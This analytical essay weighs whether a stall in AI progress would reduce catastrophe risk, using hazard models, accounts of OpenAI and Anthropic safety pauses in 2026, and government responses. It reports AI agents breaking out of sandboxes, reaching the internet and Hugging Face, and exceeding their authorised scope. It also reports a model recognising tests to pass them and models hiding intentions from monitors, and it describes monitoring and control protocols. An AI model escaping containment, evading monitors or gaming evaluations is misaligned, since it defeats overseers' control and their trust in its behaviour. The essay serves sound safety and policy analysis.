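The last row shows the overhang worry. In this scenario, progress after the pause is only moderately fast, starting at double the normal speed and ending about a third faster than normal, but making step hazard proportional to the square of speed still reverses the result. Gan warns that his favourable figure depends on step hazard being proportional to speed.

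If safety research is again assumed to be useless, a slowdown does worse than an early pause. A rule that cuts capability research to 7.7% of computing power stretches the 18 months to 30, so the company spends more time at every level, including the most dangerous ones, and the risk rises by 5.4 points. Requiring the company to use older models for its own research delays it mostly near the end and raises the risk by 16.8 points.

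### What safety research would have to achieve

In Gan's main scenario, each month of safety research at the usual level of effort removes 8.3% of all later hazard. A year of this research at the start, while computing power stays fixed, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. Gan chose the 8.3% to match the AI Futures Project's guess that a strict safety regime would bring the risk down to about 40%, so the result isn't independent evidence that safety research works this well.

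The scenario is more useful for estimating how much safety research would be needed. By the end, the strongest system's unprotected state hazard is about 57 times a ceiling set close to the AI Futures Project's example of 1% a month per company. Getting below that ceiling would require halving the hazard nearly six times. With all computing power in safety research, one halving would take 2.9 months and the full reduction at least 17 months. At the usual 5%, the full reduction would take 47 months. If research were half as productive as assumed, both totals would double.

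The timing of the learning also matters, and Gan and Bostrom lean toward different views on it. Bostrom divides the future into the time before artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists and the time between building it and deploying it widely. Before AGI, researchers can study weaker systems and develop theory, but they don't know which design will matter, so he assumes moderate progress. Once the dangerous system exists, they can test it directly and use it to help with the research. He calls the result a "safety windfall" and assumes very rapid progress for some weeks or months, fast progress for about a year, roughly the pre-AGI rate for several years, and very little after that.

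If he is right, a stall below that level comes when each month adds relatively little safety. He advises moving quickly towards AGI and pausing briefly once it exists, and in many of his scenarios it is even worth speeding up progress before AGI.

In Gan's baseline, however, a pause at the start is best, because early knowledge makes everything that comes later safer. Moving the research computing power to safety for the first year, then following the original path at its original pace, lowers the risk from 75% to 15%. Pausing at the start remains best even if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end, unless knowledge also fades, so that half of what people learn about the first system no longer applies to the last one. In that case, the best time to start the pause is the tenth month, and the pause lowers the risk by 48 points instead of 45.

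The disagreement is largely about whether lessons from weak systems still hold for strong ones. This is especially uncertain for a stall, because the method that ends it may differ from the one researchers had been studying. If the next AI worked on new principles, knowledge could fade by far more than Gan's 50%. But even slow learning adds up over a long stall. Removing 5% of the remaining danger each year would eliminate 64% of the original danger in twenty years.

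### The fastest and slowest learners should wait least

Bostrom finds that short delays are best when safety progress is very fast, because most of the danger is soon gone, and when it is very slow, because waiting achieves almost nothing. Long delays are best only when progress is between these extremes and the initial risk is high.

One could suspect that this result follows from what Bostrom is trying to maximise, which is the expected remaining life of people alive today. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, a death rate of 2.5% a year, and that a successful superintelligence would raise their life expectancy to about 1,400 years by curing disease and ageing. On those assumptions, launching immediately is better than never launching as long as the risk of killing everyone is below about 97%. For the best delay, with no discounting of the future, he derives

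**best delay = (1/k) × ln[p(m₀ + k)/(m₀ − m₁)]**

Here *p* is the risk if AI were launched today, *k* is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero.

Someone who cares only about avoiding catastrophe can also calculate the best delay from *w*, *A* and *k*. The total hazard for a delay of *d* is *w* × *d* + *A* × e^(−*kd*), which is lowest when *d* is (1/*k*) × ln(*kA*/*w*), or zero if *kA* is smaller than *w*. The table compares the two approaches for an initial risk of 20%. The middle columns use a hazard of 0.2% a year while waiting, and the last column uses Bostrom's formula.

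| Share of the danger that safety work removes per year | Delay with the lowest catastrophe risk | Total catastrophe risk with that delay | Best delay for the life expectancy of people alive today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | none | 20% | none |
| 1% | 11 years | 19.9% | none |
| 2% | 40 years | 16.4% | none |
| 5% | 34 years | 10.2% | none |
| 10% | 23 years | 6.4% | 8 months |
| 20% | 14 years | 3.7% | 3.2 years |
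| 50% | 6 years | 1.5% | 2.6 years |
| 90% | 2.4 years | 0.6% | 1.3 years |

The same pattern appears in both cases, so it doesn't depend on counting deaths from ageing, but the dates are very different. Waiting does more harm in Bostrom's model because people die of old age in the meantime, at a rate more than ten times the hazard assumed in the middle columns. He deliberately counts only people now alive and leaves future generations for later work. He also notes that, on a view that counts future people, even very long delays can be best if they lower the risk of extinction. So his short delays are no evidence that a long stall would raise the risk of a catastrophe. A stall could improve the long-run odds and still be bad for many people now alive.

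The second and third columns also give little reason to hope that time alone will help. With safety progress of 1% a year, the best possible delay lowers the total risk only from 20% to 19.9%.

### Other dangers that AI might reduce

So far *w* has included only the danger from existing AI, but a world without better AI also has nuclear weapons and engineered viruses. Bostrom argues that a well-behaved superintelligence could help to prevent wars and counter new bioweapons. If so, delay exposes humanity to these dangers for longer. The online essay *Safe Stasis Fallacy* makes a similar point about technology in general, but adds that standing still isn't necessarily more dangerous than advancing.

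This raises *w* in the arithmetic. Suppose that war and pandemics carry a combined 0.1% risk of catastrophe a year, and that advanced AI would halve it. Each year of delay then adds another 0.05% risk, and the bar for safety research rises from about 0.9% a year to 1.1%. If those other dangers came to 1% a year and AI could remove all of them, the bar would be more than 5%. Only dangers that people create can be this large. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that natural causes of extinction carry a risk of less than one in 870,000 a year, which is far too small to justify hurrying.

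This argument holds only if AI reduces these dangers, and it might increase them instead. Bostrom thinks that systems just short of general intelligence are more likely to make the world more dangerous than safer, for instance by spreading the ability to make biological weapons. A stall below that level would delay this harm as well as AI's help against other dangers. People would also keep using existing AI to design vaccines or find flaws in software, so a stall wouldn't remove all of AI's contribution to defence. The argument seems to have some merit, but it is decisive only if the other dangers are large and AI is unusually good at reducing them.

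### From a chosen pause to an unchosen stall

Most of these models describe a pause, in which someone chooses when to start, how to use the computing power and when to resume. Nobody makes these choices in a stall. The comparison of *w* with *k* × *A* still applies, because the hazard doesn't depend on why progress stopped, but several of the more encouraging results don't carry over.

In Gan's scenario, an early pause lowers the risk and a late one can raise it, but nobody chooses when a stall happens. A stall in late 2026 would have come before his starting point, because AI doesn't yet fully automate software engineering. The hazard of losing control over existing systems might then be even lower than his 0.00235 a month. However, his model leaves out misuse, so it can't be used to estimate the total hazard of a stall.

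The largest reductions in his model also come from moving computing power into safety research. Companies could do this during a stall, but they would have at least as much reason to look for the next breakthrough or serve more customers. In the model, a company that uses all its computing power to serve customers still learns something about safety, at half the usual speed.

The pause without learning lowers the risk only because computing power keeps growing, so the result could carry over to a stall caused by a shortage of ideas. A stall caused by a shortage of money would be closer to the case in which computing power stops growing and the risk rises slightly. A growing stock of chips shortens the time spent at dangerous levels but also makes progress faster once it resumes. Which effect is larger depends on *n*, the unmeasured link between speed and step hazard. Gan's best results also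 require the company to resume at its original pace, which after a one-year pause means cutting the share of its computing power used for capability research from half to an eighth. A company that had just found its way out of a stall, with competitors close behind, would probably not accept that limit.

Finally, because nobody would know how long a stall would last, it would be less valuable than a pause of fixed length equal to the stall's average. With a 20% step risk, a hazard of 0.2% a year while waiting, and safety research that removes 5% of the danger a year, a wait of exactly twenty years brings the total risk down to 11.3%. If the stall instead had the same chance of ending each year and lasted twenty years on average, the total would be 13.9%. Many such stalls end after a few years, when little research has been done, and the occasional very long one adds exposure after most of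 the useful research is over. If safety research removes only 1% of the danger a year, any stall longer than about 23 years leaves the total risk higher than it would be with no stall.

A stall doesn't rule out a deliberate pause later. Once progress resumed and a dangerous system existed, its developers could still stop for a few months to study it, which is when Bostrom expects the fastest learning. The pause would add to any benefit from the stall if the developer had enough of a lead, or an agreement with its rivals, to stop then.

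## What safety researchers do with extra time

In the worked example, waiting lowers the total risk only if safety research removes more than about 0.9% of the remaining danger a year. Nobody has measured this rate, *k*. One argument is that it would fall close to zero in a stall. The evidence against this is a short record, mostly from 2026, of what researchers learned from existing models and what AI companies did when they stopped some of their own work.

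### Do researchers need new models?

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who opposed a pause in AI development, argued in 2023 that a pause would lead to a "winter" in alignment research. Her evidence was the period before OpenAI launched the language model GPT-3 in 2020. Alignment researchers then had nothing resembling a general intelligence to experiment on, so they worked on theory, argued about philosophy online and occasionally ran toy experiments. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the leading group doing theoretical work, later conceded that its efforts had failed. Researchers made progress once they had real systems to study. For example, they turned hard-to-control text predictors into useful assistants by training them on people's ratings of their answers. Belrose thought that during a pause, plausible but false ideas would become orthodoxy because no experiment could refute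 them.

One critic replied that the failure of an early approach is weak evidence about whether later ones are working. The critic also objected that training a model to be polite may only teach it to play a nicer character, without changing its goals. If so, newer models have brought less progress than Belrose thought, and researchers would lose less from a plateau.

Her argument has a bigger gap when applied to a stall. She compared a time without capable models to a time with them, but in a stall researchers would still have every model built so far. Alignment research would come to a halt only if they soon had nothing left to learn from those models.

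Dario Amodei thinks safety researchers can still learn a great deal from current models, which he calls "an almost endless gold mine of insight". In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he largely agrees with Belrose about 2023. He compares studying the alignment risks of models at that time to doing experiments on bacteria to learn about human psychology, because the models could not yet act coherently as agents or deceive anyone in a significant way. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong, if companies spent it on alignment. According to the Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would use the time for alignment, better-run operations, more testing, and interpretability, which is the study of what happens inside a model.

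He gives no number. If "greatly" means by half and the time is two years, research would have to remove about 29% of the remaining danger each year. Even a tenth of that rate would exceed the 0.9% threshold.

But Amodei's "pacing" is a slowdown in which companies keep training models, so researchers would still get new and somewhat stronger systems to study. Bostrom also expects the fastest learning to come once the dangerous system exists. In a stall, no stronger systems arrive, which is what worries Belrose. As a partial substitute, researchers can develop a method on a model from 2024 and check whether it still works on one from 2026. They would learn something about how well lessons carry over from weaker systems to stronger ones, but only up to the level where progress stopped.

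### Time that nobody has to win

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes about this in a personal capacity, argues that at each stage of AI development, people need enough time to make sure the next stage's systems won't destroy humanity. He has high hopes for AI systems that do alignment research, because human researchers are scarce and slow, but he thinks the amount of time those systems had would still matter.

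A company can get time by "burning a lead", which means getting ahead of its rivals and then slowing down to work on safety until they catch up. The time gained is limited to the length of the lead, and leads in AI are short. According to Amodei, American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

A plateau would hold back all developers at once, without a treaty, and might last for years. Carlsmith thinks the strictest bans can block the alignment research they are supposed to make time for. A plateau would avoid this problem because researchers could still train any model they had the money for and study its internals.

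Belrose would still have a reason not to wait, because she put the existential risk from a technical failure of alignment at only 1 to 2%, which leaves safety research little danger to remove. At the worked example's hazard of 0.2% a year, research would have to remove 10% to 20% of that alignment risk each year to offset the hazard of waiting. Part of her disagreement with Amodei is therefore about how dangerous powerful AI would be, and evidence that researchers keep busy during a stall can't settle that part.

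### Learning from models that already exist

An episode at Anthropic gives some support to both sides. When the company ran its existing alignment tests on a new model, Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When researchers identified a pattern in the model's internal activity that accompanied this awareness and subtracted it, the rate rose to roughly 8%.

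Belrose could say that researchers learned the old tests no longer worked only because of a newer model. If progress had stopped one model earlier, they might have gone on trusting those tests. But the repair did not require a model more advanced than Sonnet 4.5, and it was only partial. On the same system, researchers could still try to remove the rest of the awareness, check whether 8% is the right figure, and look for other tests that had failed in less obvious ways.

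Outside testers also have a backlog. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers say they now get far less time to study a model before its release, and that the rising cost of computing power further limits their work. A stall would ease the time problem, since testers could spend a year on a model that they now see only briefly. Their complaints that they can't finish suggest that researchers still have much to learn from current models.

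AI systems can also do some of the research. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues published a study of automated alignment researchers, AI systems that worked on ten target failures. Twenty-eight human researchers covered seven of the ten, though Anthropic does not present the study as a direct comparison between people and machines. Companies can already use existing models for this kind of work, which matters more for a stall than which group did better. If progress stopped, companies could increase the supply of research labour by running more copies of the same models, probably at a falling price. Researchers had nothing like this before 2020, so that period is a poor guide to a stall that began now.

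### OpenAI's pauses

The companies' pauses in 2026 show what they do with extra time. In July, AI agents in an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release and shifted resources towards safety.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes how OpenAI's engineers isolated untrusted code more strictly, tightened network restrictions, removed shared services that might be vulnerable and attacked their own training environments to find weaknesses. They also extended their monitoring. Classifiers inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise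 an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

Reinforcement learning then resumed under the tighter controls. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it did smaller training runs and tested its safeguards. Much of the work on Astra, then its next flagship model, waited until engineers had moved it to more secure systems. Some of the company's safety and alignment research also had to move. OpenAI moved that research first, but a halt in AI work can evidently delay the research it is meant to help.

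A second halt, covering training of OpenAI's most capable models, followed in September after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. It ended on 1 October, 11 days after it began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of their own restricted environments. The agents succeeded, moving between systems, reaching the live internet and finding ways to communicate across barriers meant to separate them. The company fixed the flaws, barred internet access and restarted training.

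One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much web software uses. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that attackers could have used it to run their own code on affected systems. Brotli's source code had contained a fix since February, before anyone knew the bug was a security problem, but no new version had come out. The September halt is probably the best evidence from 2026 against the idea that learning stops without new models, because existing agents found previously unknown vulnerabilities in less than two weeks. But these were weaknesses in the systems around the models, and finding them revealed little about the models' goals.

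In late September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The company had released GPT-6.2 Astra by early December, so customers waited at most about two months.

### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic said in August that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks and moved about 150 engineers. In November it delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and most expensive phase of training, from that month to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to secure its model weights (the parameters a thief would need) and to improve alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if the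 improvements weren't good enough by January.

Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) gives the fullest account of how Anthropic is using the time. Over the preceding months, the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from the teams for reinforcement learning, pretraining and running models. More than 100 others were due to follow and may include some of the 150 from August. Staff are reviewing the reinforcement learning environments and pretraining data to improve alignment, and the most sensitive models now run only on clusters with tightly restricted access. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that Anthropic has dealt with more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and is replacing outside software components with its own.

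Smaller-scale research continues during the delay, and Amodei acknowledges that it will make up for part of the lost time. A stall would be similar, because researchers would also keep looking for better methods while large training runs were on hold.

Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During those days, the company won't use the model for research on making later models more capable, but safety and security teams can use it if the company judges it safe to run internally. Two weeks is a short time to study a new system, and Amodei wants a law that would require 60 to 90 days. The rule gives safety researchers a head start with each new frontier model, which is useful if Belrose and Bostrom are right about when people learn most, but a plateau would produce no such models until it ended.

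Most of both companies' work during these pauses was on security and monitoring. In the terms of the models discussed earlier, this lowers the hazard rate of existing systems more directly than the risk of the next step. Some of it should carry over, because better isolation can also help contain a stronger system. Monitoring is less certain to carry over. The Straits Times' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* reports that OpenAI's 2025 research found that a model that knows it is being watched can learn to hide its intentions in its reasoning. Anthropic's review of its training environments and data is closer to alignment research in Amodei's sense, but the company won't know whether it worked until it has trained the next model.

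### What outsiders could check

Outsiders could check very little of this. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes. OpenAI also said its own September tests had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. That is reassuring if the tests were good, but outsiders can't easily judge them.

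Both companies have promised to let independent evaluators work inside them with access like an employee's. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that evaluators have started at Anthropic. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, gives the companies credit for this but says they aren't providing the full access they promised, because they have intellectual property to protect. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, points to Amodei's admission about Anthropic's own reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

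Even complete access would not reveal *k*. Measuring it would require estimates of the danger before and after a period of research, and the companies have published no such estimates for these pauses. They report effort instead, such as staff moved and vulnerabilities closed.

### From weeks to years

The longest of the pauses with a stated length is Anthropic's six-week delay, and two years is about 17 times as long. Progress in the first weeks of a pause is probably faster than it would be later, because people start with the problems that are easiest to find and fix. A company that closes 18,000 vulnerabilities in one autumn won't necessarily close as many in the next, and the remaining ones may be harder. But short pauses could also understate what a long stall would allow. Eleven days is too short to develop a new theory of how a model's goals form, and a company that expects to resume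 within weeks has no reason to start a five-year research programme.

Fixing known failures is also weak evidence about unknown ones. OpenAI's agents were looking for ways out of their environments, and the automated researchers worked on failures that people had already chosen. Anthropic noticed the problem with its alignment tests because a score of 0% looked too good to be true, and it might have mistaken a smaller drop for progress. The failures that matter most for catastrophic risk may appear only in systems more capable than any built so far. If so, researchers would have time to think about those failures during a long stall, but no systems in which to test for them.

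Finally, safety work costs money. OpenAI's extra monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed for the activity it covers, and the company says its stricter standards have caused significant costs and delays. In 2026 the leading companies could easily afford this. Anthropic had just raised $81 billion on the stock market when it announced its delay, and its shares rose 15.9% that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Investors evidently don't mind a six-week delay to a model they still expect. They might be less patient with a company that had no better model coming, and a stall caused by a shortage of money would put safety budgets under pressure from the start.

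Safety teams can be vulnerable even when AI companies are doing well. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dissolved its central Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed severe or catastrophic risks. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026), OpenAI denied this and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety.

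If a shortage of ideas caused the stall, the effect on safety staff could go either way. Capability researchers whose usual methods had stopped working might move to safety, as some of Anthropic's did in 2026, or their employers might send them to look for the next breakthrough. If safety research ran at half speed, as Gan assumes for a company that only serves customers, a *k* of 5% would fall to 2.5%, which is still high enough for the stall to do more good than harm. A *k* of 1.5% would fall to 0.75%, and the stall would do more harm than good.

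## What governments do when progress seems slow

A stall would give time to governments as well as to researchers. In the worked example, a twenty-year stall is worthwhile if the later step risk falls from 20% to 18.6%, and a law that made companies prove their systems safe before release might achieve that reduction on its own. But governments could also repeal rules or lose interest during the stall, which would raise the step risk.

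### The case for complacency

In *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear*, Anton Leicht (2024) expects governments to waste the time a slowdown gives them. Leicht, who works on AI policy at the think tank KIRA, was writing in August 2024, when investors had begun to ask whether AI would ever make a profit. He argues that when no startling new models appear, politicians feel relieved and lose interest in regulation. The people who called for rules because danger was growing fast now seem to have raised a false alarm, so policymakers distrust their next proposal too. Companies also press for fewer rules, arguing that these hold back the innovation that would end the slump.

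This matters more if plateaus are temporary. Leicht expects them to be, and thinks the overhang could make progress explosive afterwards. The next systems may also bring different dangers. Deep learning, the method behind present systems, made AI decisions harder to inspect than those of simple algorithms, but it doesn't seem to produce the single-minded maximisers that early writers on existential risk feared. Rules written for one kind of AI may therefore not suit the next.

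He advises people who argue for regulation to hedge their predictions and say openly that progress might stall, so that a stall doesn't discredit them. He recommends that governments develop regulators with the expertise, access and tools to follow the field, who would be useful whether progress stalled or continued. This advice seems good even if one doubts the rest of his argument, which is about incentives and doesn't cite a government that behaved this way.

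Some people hope instead that a slowdown would let slow institutions catch up. In November 2024, as reports of a slowdown spread, Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall* pointed out that people worried about AI could welcome the news, since society would have more time to align the systems and adapt to them. But Platformer thought this might be wishful thinking, mainly because AI companies seemed to have found other ways to improve their models. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, also made the point about time in the title *Slower Scaling Gives Us Barely Enough Time To Invent Safe AI* (2024).

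If AI progress stalled, legislators might lose interest while the officials they had already hired kept learning, and those officials would be regulating systems that no longer changed every few months.

### Two slowdowns that weren't

Twice in recent years, many people believed for some weeks that AI progress had stalled, first in November 2024. Time summarised reports that bigger models were bringing diminishing returns and that OpenAI's unreleased Orion model had disappointed the company. Matthew Sparks (2024) wrote in *Growing Signs of AI Development Slowdown*, a policy note from Georgetown's law school, that explosive growth in AI might be ending. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, warned policymakers not to treat a plateau in one phase of training as a hard limit.

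Time magazine asked whether reports of slowing AI progress might push safety off the agenda. The apparent speed of progress after GPT-4's release had pushed safety up the agenda in 2023, when more than 30,000 people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training more powerful models.

AI safety slipped off the agenda in Congress in late 2024. Axios (2024) reported in December that the mood there had shifted from urgency to a hands-off approach. The election of 5 November explains this much better than the reports that AI progress had hit a wall. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, said he had agreed with the Speaker of the House to pass AI legislation by the end of the year, but that Senate Republicans walked away after the elections. Ted Cruz, who was about to chair the committee responsible for the bills, objected to them as an extension of the Biden administration's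 approach. Axios described companies at the time as "charging ahead" with increasingly powerful products, so it clearly didn't think slow progress had caused the shift.

The second time was August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 and many people found it underwhelming. Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* argued that they were misreading the release. GPT-5 wasn't a much bigger model than its predecessors, and it fell exactly on METR's exponential trend for the length of tasks AI can do. The article warned that policymakers might miss this and feel falsely secure.

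Its main example was David Sacks, a Silicon Valley investor who was advising the White House on AI and crypto. According to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025), he wrote on 9 August, two days after the launch, that "Doomer narratives were wrong". Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprints the post. He argued that these narratives depended on a rapid take-off, in which one model improves itself and leaves the others behind. Instead, he wrote, the leading models had similar scores and companies kept overtaking one another. He added that AI still needed people to set its goals, prompt it and check its work. He concluded that predictions of mass job losses were as overhyped as AGI.

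Sacks praised "strong improvement" across the leading companies, never mentioned GPT-5, and allowed that the situation could change. Still, he treated the absence of a take-off as a refutation of everyone who had warned about AI, which is close to what Leicht had predicted. *AI 2027*, the best-known forecast of a take-off, put it in 2027, so the lack of one by 2025 was hardly evidence against the forecast.

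Sriram Krishnan, the senior White House policy adviser on AI, called the notion of imminent AGI "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong". In September, Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025) reported his view that winning the race meant getting most of the world to use American chips, models and applications. Someone who sees the race as a contest for customers has less reason to prepare for dangerous new abilities.

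The disappointment probably did not change either man's mind. *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate* (Lichtenberg, 2025) describes the post as part of an argument that had been going on for years. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Sacks was equating calls for more safety infrastructure with giving up the AI race, although by then hardly anyone thought GPT-5 had marked the end of progress. The apparent slowdown probably gave him a new argument for a position he already held.

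Industry also pushed for fewer rules that August, as Leicht would have expected. Transformer reports that the Consumer Technology Association urged California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to oppose five AI bills. One was SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Newsom signed it at the end of September, less than two months after GPT-5 came out.

The two episodes are some evidence that an apparent slowdown helps people who already oppose regulation, but almost none that it changes policy. They are also a poor test of a long plateau. Both ended within months because new models kept arriving, which left too little time for legislators' concern to fade.

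### After the alarm of 2026

The summer of 2026 was the opposite case, because progress was fast and something had visibly gone wrong. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. By the end of that month, a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" was circulating, and Wright and Elmore (2026) were already discussing whether it asked for too little. They also discussed what they called a "striking" shift in mood. Holly Elmore would be expected to want more, since she runs PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt. Rodriguez (2026) reports that two thirds of Americans now think AI is moving too fast, and that politicians of both parties are worried.

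California's SB 813 followed. The bill began in 2025 as a plan for private bodies to certify AI models. On 25 September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on superintelligence and a channel for handling AI incidents, according to Reuters. Four days later, the heads of six technology companies signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that companies join voluntarily.

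The accord came about ten weeks after the break-in, which is very fast for a government, but no court can enforce it. A dialogue is also only an agreement to talk. Alarm evidently gets politicians' attention quickly, and they turn first to measures that don't need a legislature.

This pattern fits Leicht's view, since if fear produces action, calm probably produces less of it. But a stall wouldn't necessarily be calm. The agents in the July incident ran on models that OpenAI had already built, so a stall that began a week earlier would not have prevented it. A similar accident in the third year of a plateau might frighten politicians just as much.

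Several things also happened in 2026 without an alarm, or in spite of one:

- Illinois enacted an AI law, SB 315, before the July incident became public.
- Krishnan helped to broker early access deals with Google, Microsoft and xAI before he left the White House at the end of June, as The Next Web's *Trump’s top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down* reports. So an official who had dismissed imminent AGI went on to arrange closer contact with the companies building AI.
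- The European Union postponed its rules for high-risk AI, such as systems that screen job applicants. The postponement took effect on 27 July, in the middle of the alarm, according to the National Law Review.

The European Commission had proposed the delay in November 2025, partly because the technical standards for companies weren't ready. By July the process was nearly finished, and one bad month would not reverse it.

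It is hard to draw firm conclusions from so few cases, because other things changed at the same time. The biggest change was a new US administration, which wanted to deregulate AI whatever the latest model could do and arrived just as people began to talk about AI progress hitting a wall. In 2026, fast progress and a serious accident coincided, so nobody can tell which moved politicians. Competition with China affects policy in every period, and it could lead to a third response to a stall, besides complacency and preparation. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told Time that if the United States stalled at the frontier, the result could be a national push for breakthroughs.

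### How long a law takes

The European Union's AI Act is the best-documented case of a government trying to regulate AI comprehensively. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT's release, and legislators later had to add rules for general-purpose models, which the proposal had hardly considered. The Act entered into force in August 2024, the duties for general-purpose models began a year later, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026, five years and four months after the proposal. The postponed duties for high-risk systems now start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system, about seven years after the proposal.

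Over those five years and four months, the computing power used to train frontier models would have grown more than a thousandfold at the usual rate of fourfold a year. In a stall, the best systems at the end would be much like those at the start, so lawmakers wouldn't have to rewrite the rules halfway through. This is the best reason to think institutions could catch up.

But the stall has to last long enough. Suppose it has the same chance of ending each year, however long it has already lasted. If such stalls last twenty years on average, about three quarters of them would last long enough for a law that took as long as the European one. If they last five years on average, only about a third would. Both figures assume that legislators start on the first day of the stall, when Leicht thinks they would be least interested. If they start three years later, the shares fall to about two thirds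 and one fifth.

Governments can take some useful measures more quickly than others. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, told Reed (2026) that any government can work alone on defences against biological and cyber attacks, whereas short emergency pauses and a treaty for a longer slowdown both need other people to agree. Defensive work would be worth doing in a stall even if a government no longer expected AGI, because attackers could keep using existing models.

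Irving also thinks many safety researchers in AI companies should move to government, since companies already have a lot of them and each additional one achieves less. At the AI Security Institute, he found that other governments took research more seriously when a government presented it. If the stall made companies cut their safety staff, governments would have a good opportunity to hire them, provided officials still wanted to.

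A stall might also make some laws easier to pass. Rodriguez discusses one option, a system of checkpoints, in which a company that reaches a dangerous level of capability has to prove it can control the model before making it stronger. Companies resist rules like this partly because every week of delay helps their rivals. During a stall, no company would be near the next checkpoint, so agreeing to one would mean giving up almost nothing at the time. Proving that a model is safe would still be difficult. According to Rodriguez, OpenAI's Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and regulators could use the stall to develop better tests.

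### Why an agreement to halt wears out

An international agreement to halt AI development would give governments time even if progress did not stall on its own. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo about one such proposal, called Plan A, in which the United States and China slow down together. They would agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 with AI at the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, finds that a pause like this between two rivals gets harder to sustain over time, even if both sides comply.

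In his main example, one country leads and the other is six months behind. If the leader stops and the follower doesn't, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, not six, because about 81% of its initial progress comes from copying the leader's ideas, and there is less to copy as the gap closes. If both countries stop and the follower later restarts in secret, the catch-up time is how long the leader has to notice and respond before the follower overtakes it.

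Computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause, as in Gan's model of a single company, so the longer a follower complies before cheating, the less time it needs to catch up. Catching up takes 8.6 months after one year of compliance and 5.7 months after two, although the gap between the two countries hasn't changed.

The agreement holds only if inspectors make cheating unattractive at a price both countries will pay. Gan represents inspections by a rate, *m*, the average number of times a month that they would expose a secret programme. Over a response time of *w* months, the chance of exposure is 1 − e^(−*mw*). He gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats successfully, and 1.0 if both race. Cheating stops paying when

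**m ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0)/(2.5 − 1.0)] / w ≈ 0.383 / w**

Inspections at rate *m* cost each country 27 × *m*. A country gains 1.5 from the agreement compared with a race, so it will accept a rate of at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056 a month. Both conditions can hold only if *w* is at least 6.9 months. The catch-up time falls below that after 18.9 months, and from then on, enough inspections to deter cheating would cost more than the agreement is worth.

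The date moves a lot when Gan changes his assumptions:

| Assumption changed | Month until which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None (main example) | 18.9 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | It can't start |
| Computing power doubles every 3 months | 10.9 |
| Leader needs 2 months to restart | 10.9 |
| Follower has as much computing power as the leader but is still 6 months behind | It can't start |
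| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |

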